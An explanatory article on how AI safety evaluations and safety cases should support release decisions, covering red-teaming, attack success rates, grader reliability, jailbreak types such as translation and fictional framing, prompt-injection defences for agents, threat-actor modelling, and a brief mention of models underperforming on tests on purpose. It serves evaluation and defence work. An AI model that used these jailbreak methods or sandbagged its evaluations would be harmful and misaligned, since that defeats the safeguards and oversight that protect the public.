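# What an AI safety evaluation must show to support a deployment decision

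## Safety cases and the five things a deployment decision needs

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI system could cause harm or help a person cause it. AI developers evaluate their own systems, and government institutes and outside firms also evaluate some of them. The results matter mostly for deciding whether to release a system, to whom, with what restrictions, and when to withdraw it.

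*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that has built an AI assistant and must decide whether to sell access to it. The developer's tests show that, without added protections, the assistant would give a novice meaningful help towards causing large-scale harm. The novice is defined as a "lone wolf" with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has since added protections and tested those as well. It now has plenty of data, and the hard part is deciding whether the data justify release.

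### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a system from helping people cause harm. As safeguards, the hypothetical developer trains the assistant to refuse certain requests, runs classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), checks customers' identities, bans accounts, and pays outsiders who report weaknesses in these defenses. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the system "pre-mitigation" without its safeguards and "post-mitigation" with them. Their pre-mitigation assistant answers every request, so it shows the most that an attacker could gain by getting past every safeguard.

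A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that tries to defeat the safeguards on behalf of the developer or an evaluator. Red teams often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that a grader counts as successful. If a red team makes 400 attempts and the grader counts 12 as successful, the rate is 3%. A stricter grader could produce a lower rate from the same attempts.

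A benchmark is a fixed, standardised set of questions and grading criteria used to compare models. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes benchmarks from uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the AI system. Uplift is how much the system increases a person's chance of causing harm, or the expected harm.

Testing a model is different from testing a deployed service. The model is the trained network, while the service, which is all that customers use, also includes instructions, tools, permissions, filters, accounts and monitoring. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, points out that a service can inherit a model's tendency to fail, but the failure rate measured on the model, and the safety conclusion drawn from it, may not carry over. Access controls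 may make a model's failure harmless, while a new tool may let the service cause harm that the model alone could not.

A developer can also use one model in several services, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model. If the company in the example sells its assistant through both a public website and a less filtered connection for businesses, it has two deployment decisions to make.

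### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷. The sketch covers a model open to anyone with a free online account. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and add-on software, plus some further training, and must write a new case once the system exceeds that allowance.

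Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer. A reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A list of passed tests or good practices does not meet that burden, because the developer still has to explain why the list implies that the risk is low enough.

For the assistant, a skeleton might look like this, simplified from the outline by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues:

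- Top claim: with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold T.
- Sub-claim: the only way it could raise that risk is by helping novices along one known pathway.
- Sub-claim: while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, help along that pathway does not push the risk above T.
- Sub-claim: the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the service runs.
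- Evidence: capability tests and expert analysis of threats, red-team results, and continued testing after release.

T is a level of expected harm, which a developer could measure in deaths per year or in money. Each sub-claim depends on further claims. The claim about the pathway, for instance, depends on the claims that the red team's members are on average more competent than individual novices and that the model behaves in the test as it will in deployment.

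*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes the kinds of argument that connect the claims in a safety case. One is decomposition, where the developer splits a broad claim into parts and has to argue that the parts cover the whole. Another is substitution, where the developer replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a testable one. For example, "the system is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the system fails this set of vulnerability-finding tasks". The substitution works only if the tasks resemble the real work, and the template's diagram includes that assumption as a separate claim.

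They also ask for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. A defeater for the assistant might be that the red team stopped after two days, when a determined novice would have kept going for weeks.

### Unable to cause harm, or prevented from causing it

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways a developer can defend the top claim into four types of argument. The choice among them determines what the developer has to test. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards. In a control argument, it claims that the measures around the system would prevent it from causing the harm; when the concern is misuse by people, this is more plainly called a "safeguard argument". In a trustworthiness argument, it claims that the system could cause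 the harm but reliably behaves as the developer intended. In a deference argument, it relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible at assessing safety.

In an inability argument, a red team works out how someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted system, then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out those plans. The developer trains the system further on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that this extra training would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the system will not acquire the ability during deployment, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expect trouble with the last claim, since users may connect a model to other software in ways that no red team thought of.

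A safeguard argument keeps most of this structure, but the attackers now face the safeguards, and the developer has to show that the attackers cannot get around them. The two arguments therefore need tests on different systems. A refusal is evidence for a safeguard argument but not for an inability argument, where the developer has to show that the system would fail even if it attempted the task.

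The company cannot argue inability for the assistant in the example, because its own tests showed that the pre-mitigation version helps. More developers have moved towards this position over time. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability for the systems of the day. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which accompanied their paper, warned that confidence in inability should fall as test results approach a danger threshold. Doubts that hardly matter for a weak system become important near the threshold: whether the tests capture the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the system is underperforming on purpose. By 2025 Anthropic had switched on a stricter tier of safeguards for its newest model.

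A safeguard argument can also depend on inability claims. The AI Security Institute notes that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

The first formal safety cases appeared in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Energy, petrochemical and transport firms had traditionally demonstrated safety by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push firms to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases spread as the alternative, and the defence, aerospace and self-driving vehicle industries adopted them later. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but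 Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way.

The literature on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, is recent. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published their four categories in March 2024, and papers by Buhl and colleagues and then Goemans and colleagues followed that autumn. The UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the older safety-engineering tradition, object that this work concentrates on the moment of release and neglects the choices developers make before it.

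Companies have been slower to commit. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It said that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover that training stage but not internal or external deployment. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said that the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

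### What the developer has to state

For the assistant, the most directly useful guidance is the UK institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in early 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a summary of that paper, lays out five steps:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. It can turn a line in its usage policy (users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks) into a requirement (the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out), ideally with the threat actors and the assumptions written in.
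2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards stop a person who has access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep that person out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the rest effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence from red-teaming, existing datasets or automated attacks, and brings in third parties to collect the evidence or to check it.
4. It plans regular reassessment, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards).
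5. It decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient, and writes down why.

Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope. The last step raises the hardest question, because "sufficient" must be defined by a measure and a threshold. A few months later, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledged that choosing metrics and thresholds remained a key challenge. The example safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues proposed one way to do this, which was to convert red-team effort into expected harm.

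Palia and colleagues start from the deployment decision. They use the term "illusion of evaluation" for the appearance of safety that arises when people treat a result as support for a claim that goes beyond what the test measured. They hold that no universal passing score exists, so the decision-maker must state five things: the proposed action, the claim needed to justify it, the adversary model and test budget, the uncertainty that is acceptable after the evaluation, and the assumptions or attack pathways that the evaluation left out.

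The evidence needed depends on the action. One verified case in which a model gives usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access, even without an estimate of how often this happens. Resisting every attack in a test is much weaker grounds for releasing a model, because attackers can try attacks that weren't tested.

Palia and colleagues turn this into a template, the Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record, which ties one version of a product and one claim to one decision. It has thirteen categories of fields and ends with a fill-in-the-blank sentence. For the assistant, that sentence might read, "For the version on the public website, sixty hours of red-teaming partly support the claim that a lone novice cannot get usable help within two weeks, but do not establish how well the safeguards hold up once attackers share methods, so the company should release only to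 identified customers and review the decision if a shared method appears." It is not known whether filling in such a record improves decisions. Palia and colleagues based the template on professional experience and twelve illustrative products, and they say it should remain a proposal until someone has studied its effects.

### The five parts

Together, these works yield five things the company needs before it can decide about the assistant. It needs a named threat actor, described by goal, skill, money, time and access. It needs a risk pathway, the sequence of steps from a technical failure, such as a harmful answer getting past the safeguards, to harm in the world. It needs tests of the deployed safeguards with adapted attacks, which are designed with knowledge of those specific safeguards. It needs evidence on how the defence layers fail together, since an attack that gets past one filter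 may also get past the next. It needs a decision rule, fixed before testing, that ties particular results to release, restriction, delay or withdrawal.

The five items are drawn from several works, none of which presents this full list. The threat actor has the broadest support. The AI Security Institute wants it in the statement of requirements, Goemans and colleagues build every risk model from a threat actor, a harm vector and a target, and Palia and colleagues include the adversary model in their list. The risk pathway overlaps with the harm vector, and the record that Palia and colleagues propose has fields for the entry point, failure pathway and adverse outcome.

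Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues support the need for adapted attacks, since their control arguments assume that some users will pursue their best available strategy. The record also supports this need, with a field for what the adversary knew and how it adapted. Palia and colleagues require the developer to record which decision rule applies and who has authority to accept the remaining uncertainty, but they set no threshold and warn against inventing one from a score. Under the rule from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, the developer does not deploy if the estimated risk is above a threshold T.

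The sources give the least support to checking whether the layers of safeguards fail together. The AI Security Institute accepts red-teaming of either the combined safeguards or individual components, so a developer could follow its summary and never attack the whole stack at once. Palia and colleagues include an entry for defence in depth but do not ask for evidence on whether one attack defeats several layers. GovAI finds that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and miss others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It offers only a preliminary framework for combining the results. OpenAI says that at each stage it evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. That is the right thing to evaluate, but an outsider would need to see the test results to know whether the protections are sufficient.

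## Why a safety benchmark score does not settle the decision

Suppose the company in the example runs a safety benchmark on its assistant and gets an attack success rate of 3%. That figure depends on the harmful requests in the test, the attack settings, the number of attempts per request, the grader, and the assistant's configuration. Changing any of these can give the same assistant a very different score.

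Even the division varies. In the earlier example, the red team divided 12 successes by 400 attempts. Jailbreak researchers often count by request instead. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version of the formula, which in words is:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful response ÷ all requests

The attacker gets up to K responses to each request, and the grader decides which succeed. If the red team's 400 attempts were 100 tries at each of four requests, and every request produced at least one of the 12 successes, the success rate would be 3% per attempt and 100% per request.

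### The grader

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and compared three graders. The first searched for a list of refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if it found none. The second was a classifier that had learned from human preferences between pairs of responses. The third was a larger language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was and gave refusals a zero. These are the average rates over the three models, for three of the attacks and for all eight together:

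| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight under two of the graders and last under the model grader. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses to it and found that in 31 the tested model had only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request either. The model grader isn't always the strictest, though, as the fictional framing row shows. Without reference labels from people, nobody can tell from this table which grader is right.

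In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight graders from published red-teaming papers to score 1,040 responses that two Llama models had given under one attack. One author also labeled every response by hand. By the hand labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to one model and 5.0% to the other. The attack success rates from the graders ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

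Most of the agreement comes from easy cases. The eight graders unanimously rejected 918 responses and unanimously accepted 10. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human labelled as successes.

The graders also disagreed about which model was weaker. The human labels and six of the graders put the two models about level. One classifier put the older model's rate at more than twice the newer one's, though that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the opposite result. The classifier missed many of the newer model's fake news stories and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 of the newer model's responses that the human did not count. Nearly all of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

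Some of these differences are errors, and others come from different definitions. A grader may check whether the model did what the request asked, or whether the output could plausibly hurt someone. An absurd "fake news" story about pirates might meet the first criterion but not the second. For their own labels, Wan and colleagues applied the first criterion to weapons and hacking, even if the steps would not work, and the second to fake news. Other researchers could reasonably choose differently, and labels from a single annotator are only a reference point. But researchers seldom state their choice. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

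Graders can also be inaccurate. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), a refusal detector and a model grader agreed on 52.2% of 410 responses. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22. The detector checked only the opening of each response, so it missed refusals in which the model redirected the user to something else. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports an automated grader that marked about 30% of verbatim refusals as successful attacks. With that grader, a model that refused every request could have a measured attack success rate of about 30%.

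The company can partly fix this problem. With 12 marked successes out of 400, an expert can read all 12, along with a sample of the other 388 to look for successes that were missed.

### Attempts and attack settings

More attempts raise the attack success rate even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where 90 attempts raise the chance to about 60%. Real attempts are often not independent, and some requests are harder than others, but the formula shows why a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

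They also tested the simplest possible attack, repeating the request. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, without rewording them or using a jailbreak. With one response per request, all three graders had recorded a rate of 0%. With 100 responses per request, at the default randomness setting of a common program for running such models, the rate was 100% under the refusal-phrase check and 50% under the model grader.

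The 100% figure is mostly evidence that checking for refusal phrases is unreliable, since the responses included incoherent and unrelated text that the check would count as success. The 50% figure is more worrying, but nobody had validated the grader, and repeated attempts can give both the model and the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly counts one refusal in 100 as a success, it will make that mistake at least once in a run of 100 refusals about 63% of the time. The experiment also covered only one old model, but it still gives the company a good reason to distrust any test that stops at the first refusal.

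A language model normally draws each response at random from many possible ones, so a refusal shows only what the model did in one draw. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how likely a model is to produce a harmful response across the other possible draws. They built a tree of the ways a response could continue up to a fixed length, labelled the endings with an automated grader, and calculated the total probability of reaching a harmful one. They tested four models on 100 harmful behaviours and found that a model can refuse a request in one draw and still have a substantial probability of producing harmful output. Any errors the grader makes carry over into the calculated probability.

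An attack's success rate also depends on its settings. Many automated attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often report results for only a few combinations, or only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers should report the whole spread. They ran one attack on the model Mistral-7B with 36 combinations of settings and 100 harmful requests. The best combination succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average was 15.9%, but every request had at least one combination that worked.

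Maple and colleagues propose reporting two figures alongside the usual rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and the mean rate, divided by the best rate. In this case it is (81 − 15.9) ÷ 81, or about 0.80, which means the best rate was about five times the mean. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one combination gets through, here 100%. The same attack on a more resistant model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a best rate of 17%, a mean of 2.7% and a Union Coverage of 43%. A company that saw only the 17% would underestimate how many requests someone could get through by trying all 36 combinations.

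Both figures depend on which combinations the researchers include. The mean gives every combination equal weight, including 15 that never worked on Mistral-7B and that a sensible attacker would soon drop. Union Coverage can only grow as researchers add combinations, and it allows 36 attempts per request, so some of the rise from 17% to 43% may come from the extra attempts. Coverage is still more useful than the best rate for a release decision, because a real attacker can try more than one combination.

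Comparisons between attacks can also change with the number of responses each attack is allowed. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues set the same limit of five responses for two attacks, lowering the limit for a rewording attack and raising it for a fictional framing attack. The rewording attack went from 32 percentage points ahead of the fictional framing attack to 50 points behind it.

### Requests and system configuration

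The requests in a benchmark may have little to do with the harm that worries the company. Wan and colleagues found that AdvBench was the most reused set in the papers they reviewed. Its 520 harmful requests range from weapon-making to fake reviews, so an average score over all of them is weak evidence about whether a novice could get help along the one pathway in the company's safety case.

Reusing a set of test requests also makes evidence look more plentiful than it is. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, 23 test conditions drew on the same pool of 200 requests. After a correction for this overlap, they provided about as much evidence as 2.5 independent conditions.

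A system's configuration can raise or lower its safety score. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside software agents for scientific work. Under one automated attack, GPT-5.2 had a success rate of 56% on its own and 36% inside an agent called CACTUS. Each figure comes from one run of 50 requests, so the difference is ten requests. When GPT-6-Luna was placed inside a different agent, the refusal rate for direct harmful requests fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, and the attack success rate also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. Someone reading only the refusal rates would conclude that the model had become much less safe, although harmful answers had become slightly rarer.

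Added protection can improve one safety result and worsen another. *Enmo Safety* describes a harness, an extra layer of oversight around a model. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the full harness cut the success rate of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) from 18.0% to 10.0%, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.0% to 3.3%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the product does and who uses it, which the two rates don't measure.

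Content filters also make attack success rates harder to interpret. Xin, Chen and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, point out that earlier jailbreak evaluations tested models without the filters that usually surround them. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in public-safety work, instead tested GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where a filter blocked 11 to 15 of the adversarial prompts in each condition before the model ran. GPT-5's attack success rate of 0% therefore rests on as few as 12 cases. With no successes in 12 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. The blocked attacks count in the filter's favor, but it also blocked some genuine emergencies.

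### Two defences that both scored zero

In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) built two defences for an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or transferring money. The first blocks high-risk actions unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and it limits what each action can affect, for instance by allowing payments only to approved recipients. The second tells the agent to ignore commands in outside material and filters for words such as "transfer" and "delete".

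Yin tested two defences on 30 malicious scenarios with 12 variants of attack, and on 20 ordinary tasks. With no defence, a third of the attacks succeeded. Both defences reduced the rate to zero, but the agent completed all 20 ordinary tasks with the first defence and none with the second.

The two defences also reached zero for different reasons. Under the first, the model proposed the harmful action in about half of attacks, and the defence stopped it every time. Under the second, the model proposed the action in 23% of attacks but mostly left out the details needed to carry it out. The second result depended on how this model happened to behave, so a different model or a cleverer attack could raise the rate above zero. On two further sets of tests, the second defence's rate rose to 1.9% and then 6.2%. The first defence had only one kind of breach, at a rate of 0.5%, which involved passwords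 it was not designed to protect.

Yin's evidence is thin in places. The 6.2% is one case in 16, and Yin wrote both defences and the main set of tests. Yin also attacked the instruction to the model on its own for seven rounds without breaking it, so the claim that a stronger attack would break it remains a prediction. The first defence depends on a record that attackers cannot forge. Yin cites a similar defence under which the attack success rate rose from zero to 8.8% when 10% of the confirmations were forged. Still, the result on ordinary tasks shows that a company should never accept an attack success rate of zero without asking what the system can still do.

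### What 210 benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with practice in safety engineering, where risk combines the likelihood of a failure with its severity. It found that 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, reduce safety mainly or entirely to a pass or fail rate. On such a benchmark, an insult and a set of weapon instructions can each count as one failure. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

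Most of the benchmarks also test only for known risks. The reviewers counted 170 (81%) that do this, using fixed prompts or triggers, 33 that test for new forms of anticipated risks, and two that test for unforeseen failures. About a third of all the benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

Yu and colleagues object to calling a benchmark's failure rate a "probability", because the rate describes the test prompts, not the prompts users will send. They suggest combining it with an estimate of how common prompts like those in the test are in real use. Suppose two services both fail on 3% of harmful requests, but such requests make up one message in 1,000 on the first and one in 10,000 on the second. The first will have about 30 failures per million messages and the second about three. This approach works reasonably well for everyday harms but helps less with a rare catastrophe, where a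 single determined user matters more than the average message.

### What a failure or a clean result can support

Palia and colleagues give a verified failure more weight than a clean result because one real example is enough to show that a failure is possible. To show that failures are absent or rare, a tester needs a defined population of attacks, a sound way of sampling from it, and an estimate of how often the product will face those attacks.

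Even with perfect sampling, a test in which every attack fails can only put an upper limit on the success rate. If 400 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence, or 75 successes in 10,000 attempts. Red-team attempts are also not a random sample of what attackers will do, so this calculation makes the test result look more reassuring than it is. Attackers choose methods that work, and some will design attacks for the particular safeguards they face.

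A failure counts as evidence in a deployment decision only after someone has verified it. A grader's mark isn't enough, because some graders score refusals as successful attacks, and an answer that sounds dangerous may be useless in practice. Once a failure is verified, the company would know that it has something to fix or restrict, but not how often attackers would find the failure or how large the risk is.

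### Where benchmarks are useful

Benchmarks are still useful for comparing two versions of the assistant, because their questions and grading are fixed. If the company keeps the requests, attack settings, attempts, grader and configuration the same, a jump from 3% to 9% after an update is a good reason to hold the update back and investigate. Palia and colleagues accept regression detection (checking whether an update has broken something that used to work) and matched comparison as legitimate uses of a metric. The company should still read some of the responses, because an update could change the score just by changing how the assistant words its refusals.

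Even a poor grader can also detect large differences. Wan and colleagues compared two attacks, one of which alters the model itself to remove its tendency to refuse. All eight graders gave that attack a much higher success rate, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A company can therefore use a benchmark to screen out a badly protected version cheaply before paying for weeks of expert red-teaming.

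The Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* contrasts evaluations that guide development with those that certify a system for use. The stakes are lower in development, where a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a small pilot and watch what happens. But when a test wrongly clears a system for release, the consequences usually fall on people who had no part in the measurement.

A benchmark that scores one response per request is a fair test only for users who give up after the first refusal. To use a score in the release decision, the company would at least have to know who would be making the requests and choose a realistic number of attempts for them.

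## Naming the threat actor

A threat actor is the person or group whose misuse the developer is assessing. If the company in the example names only "malicious users", its testers have to guess how much skill, money and patience those users have. A usable description covers eight things, each of which determines part of the test. The table gives these details for the novice in the example safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues.

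| Item | The novice | What it settles about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Large-scale harm along one known pathway | Which harmful requests the experts write |
| Expertise | Little or none in the relevant field | Whom the developer recruits |
| Money | Less than $30,000 | What the red team can buy, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets |
| Time | More than two weeks per attempt | How long the red team keeps trying |
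| Access to the system | The assistant as customers get it, with its safeguards on | Which version the red team attacks |
| Number of accounts | Few, because identity checks make it hard to return after a ban | How heavily a ban counts against the red team |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Whatever the developer publishes and other users share | What the red team can read beforehand |
| Number of actors | Experts' estimate of attempts per year | How widely, and for how long, the developer searches for weaknesses |

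The number of actors also enters the estimate of total risk, since ten expected attempts a year are worse than one.

### Matching the red team to the novice

The developer needs red-team members who are at least as good as the novice at getting past safeguards. This skill is separate from subject expertise, since someone who knows no chemistry may have spent years tricking chatbots. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer hire contractors for their record of evading safeguards and run a public bounty programme to attract a wider range of people.

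Contractors must also be as motivated to succeed as a real attacker, and on a flat wage they may get bored. The developer therefore pays them a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than the others, and avoids hiring anyone with shares in the company, because shareholders would gain from a release.

A novice may not be able to tell whether the assistant's answer is correct, and could lose weeks acting on a wrong one. The most realistic test would hide the correct answers from the red team and penalise each wrong submission heavily. Clymer and colleagues use an easier test in their example, letting red-team members submit an answer every five minutes without penalty and see a score each time. This should make the red team faster than the novice, so the test is more likely to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

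Account bans are awkward to test, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. In the example, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells members when it would have banned them, and adds hours to their recorded time. A separate red team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how many hours to add for each ban. Some ways around those checks are illegal, so the developer relies on expert judgment for these.

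The number of answers a novice can use in a day also affects the design. The developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found. A red-team member with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update, but the experts in the example judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three successful requests, so that the red team doesn't get an advantage the novice would never use.

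Clymer and colleagues chose the $30,000 and two-week figures for a hypothetical case, and a real company would have to defend its own. The two-week figure needs particular care because the example assumes that anyone who spends less time will fail, and so doesn't count shorter efforts as attempts. If the assistant let someone succeed in a weekend, the risk estimate would leave that person out.

### Developers without security training

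*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) works through a cybersecurity case. A decision-maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that the system would enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure.

That description still covers too many people, so Gekker and colleagues narrow it. Their decision-maker is concerned only with the next year, with infrastructure in one jurisdiction, and with insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure operators. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, evaluators can skip nuclear scenarios.

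Choosing insiders as the threat actor determines which abilities are worth testing. These insiders can already program and know something about the systems they work on, so an AI system that helps with either adds little. They also don't need to research the target from outside. They lack the ability to move from a computer they can use to others on the same network, so Gekker and colleagues chose that as the ability to test.

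Their example threshold is that the AI system can produce code that moves through the network and causes damage 10% of the time. Evaluators can run this test against the security products that the jurisdiction requires its infrastructure operators to use. Code that those products would catch is much less concerning.

This demonstrates well how an actor leads to a test, but Gekker and colleagues don't say how much time or money the insider has, or how many tries. Code that rarely works on one try may well work over many, but a real insider might not get many, because each failure could alert the security staff. Without that information, it is hard to say whether 10% is too strict or too lenient. Gekker and colleagues also base their guidelines on experience and list experimental validation as future work.

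### When the same result means different things

Suppose the company's red team needs 200 hours to get a full set of useful answers out of the assistant. A novice working alone would need five full-time weeks, and many would probably give up. A criminal group of ten that could divide the work would need about 20 hours per person. If one of them posted the method online, the novice might not have to do any of this work.

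A scoring method can also suit one actor and mislead about another. Gekker and colleagues point out that under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that gets 90% of a process right and fails at the last step scores zero. That score is sensible if the concern is a model acting alone, since the attack failed, but it understates the risk from an expert who can do the last step without help, because the model has completed most of the process. For that actor, evaluators would do better to score each step separately.

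Where the attacker starts also matters. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from a test in which AI models had to gain administrative control of the research systems in a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But a setup error had given the models more access to internal services than the institute intended, though no login credentials. The institute called this "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), as if an attacker had already got in.

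That result is alarming for a decision-maker who fears insiders, because an insider starts from a similar position. It is weaker evidence about an outsider, who would still have to get into the network. The institute plans to test both starting points separately. Because the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, the result shows what the model can do for either actor, but not what a customer could get from the service. The test also had no security team watching the network.

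### Skill tiers and AI help

Many company policies describe attackers by skill level. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published. Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Magic, a smaller developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Microsoft has one level for low- to medium-skilled actors and another that also covers well-resourced experts.

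Other companies, including OpenAI, named no actor in their thresholds. Jackson and colleagues object that a statement such as "the model can automate attacks on hardened targets" is ambiguous, since the model could be in the hands of a novice or an expert. Evaluators who test without expert help may then underestimate the risk. The companies that do name an actor describe very different people. Magic's student has over 30 times as much money as the novice in the example, so testing with a red team that matches one provides little evidence about the risk from the other.

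AI help also makes skill tiers less stable. Jackson and colleagues cite an Anthropic investigation of a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Jackson and colleagues conclude that defenders can no longer infer how complex an attack will be from the attacker's skill. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they are enough to cast doubt on using skill tiers to predict what someone can do.

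Budgets have the same problem. In the institute's simulated network, a typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the novice's $30,000 would pay for about 70 runs with the older model or 178 with the newer one. A budget limit can therefore describe a more dangerous person after a new model comes out, even if the dollar figure stays the same. The institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so these results don't show that a novice could do the same damage.

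The company should therefore describe the novice's skill before any AI help and use the test to measure what the assistant adds. If it defines a novice as someone who can manage only simple attacks, it assumes the result that the test is supposed to measure. The red team should also have whatever other AI models the novice could use, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. The company should revisit its description of the novice when those models improve.

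### Well-resourced states

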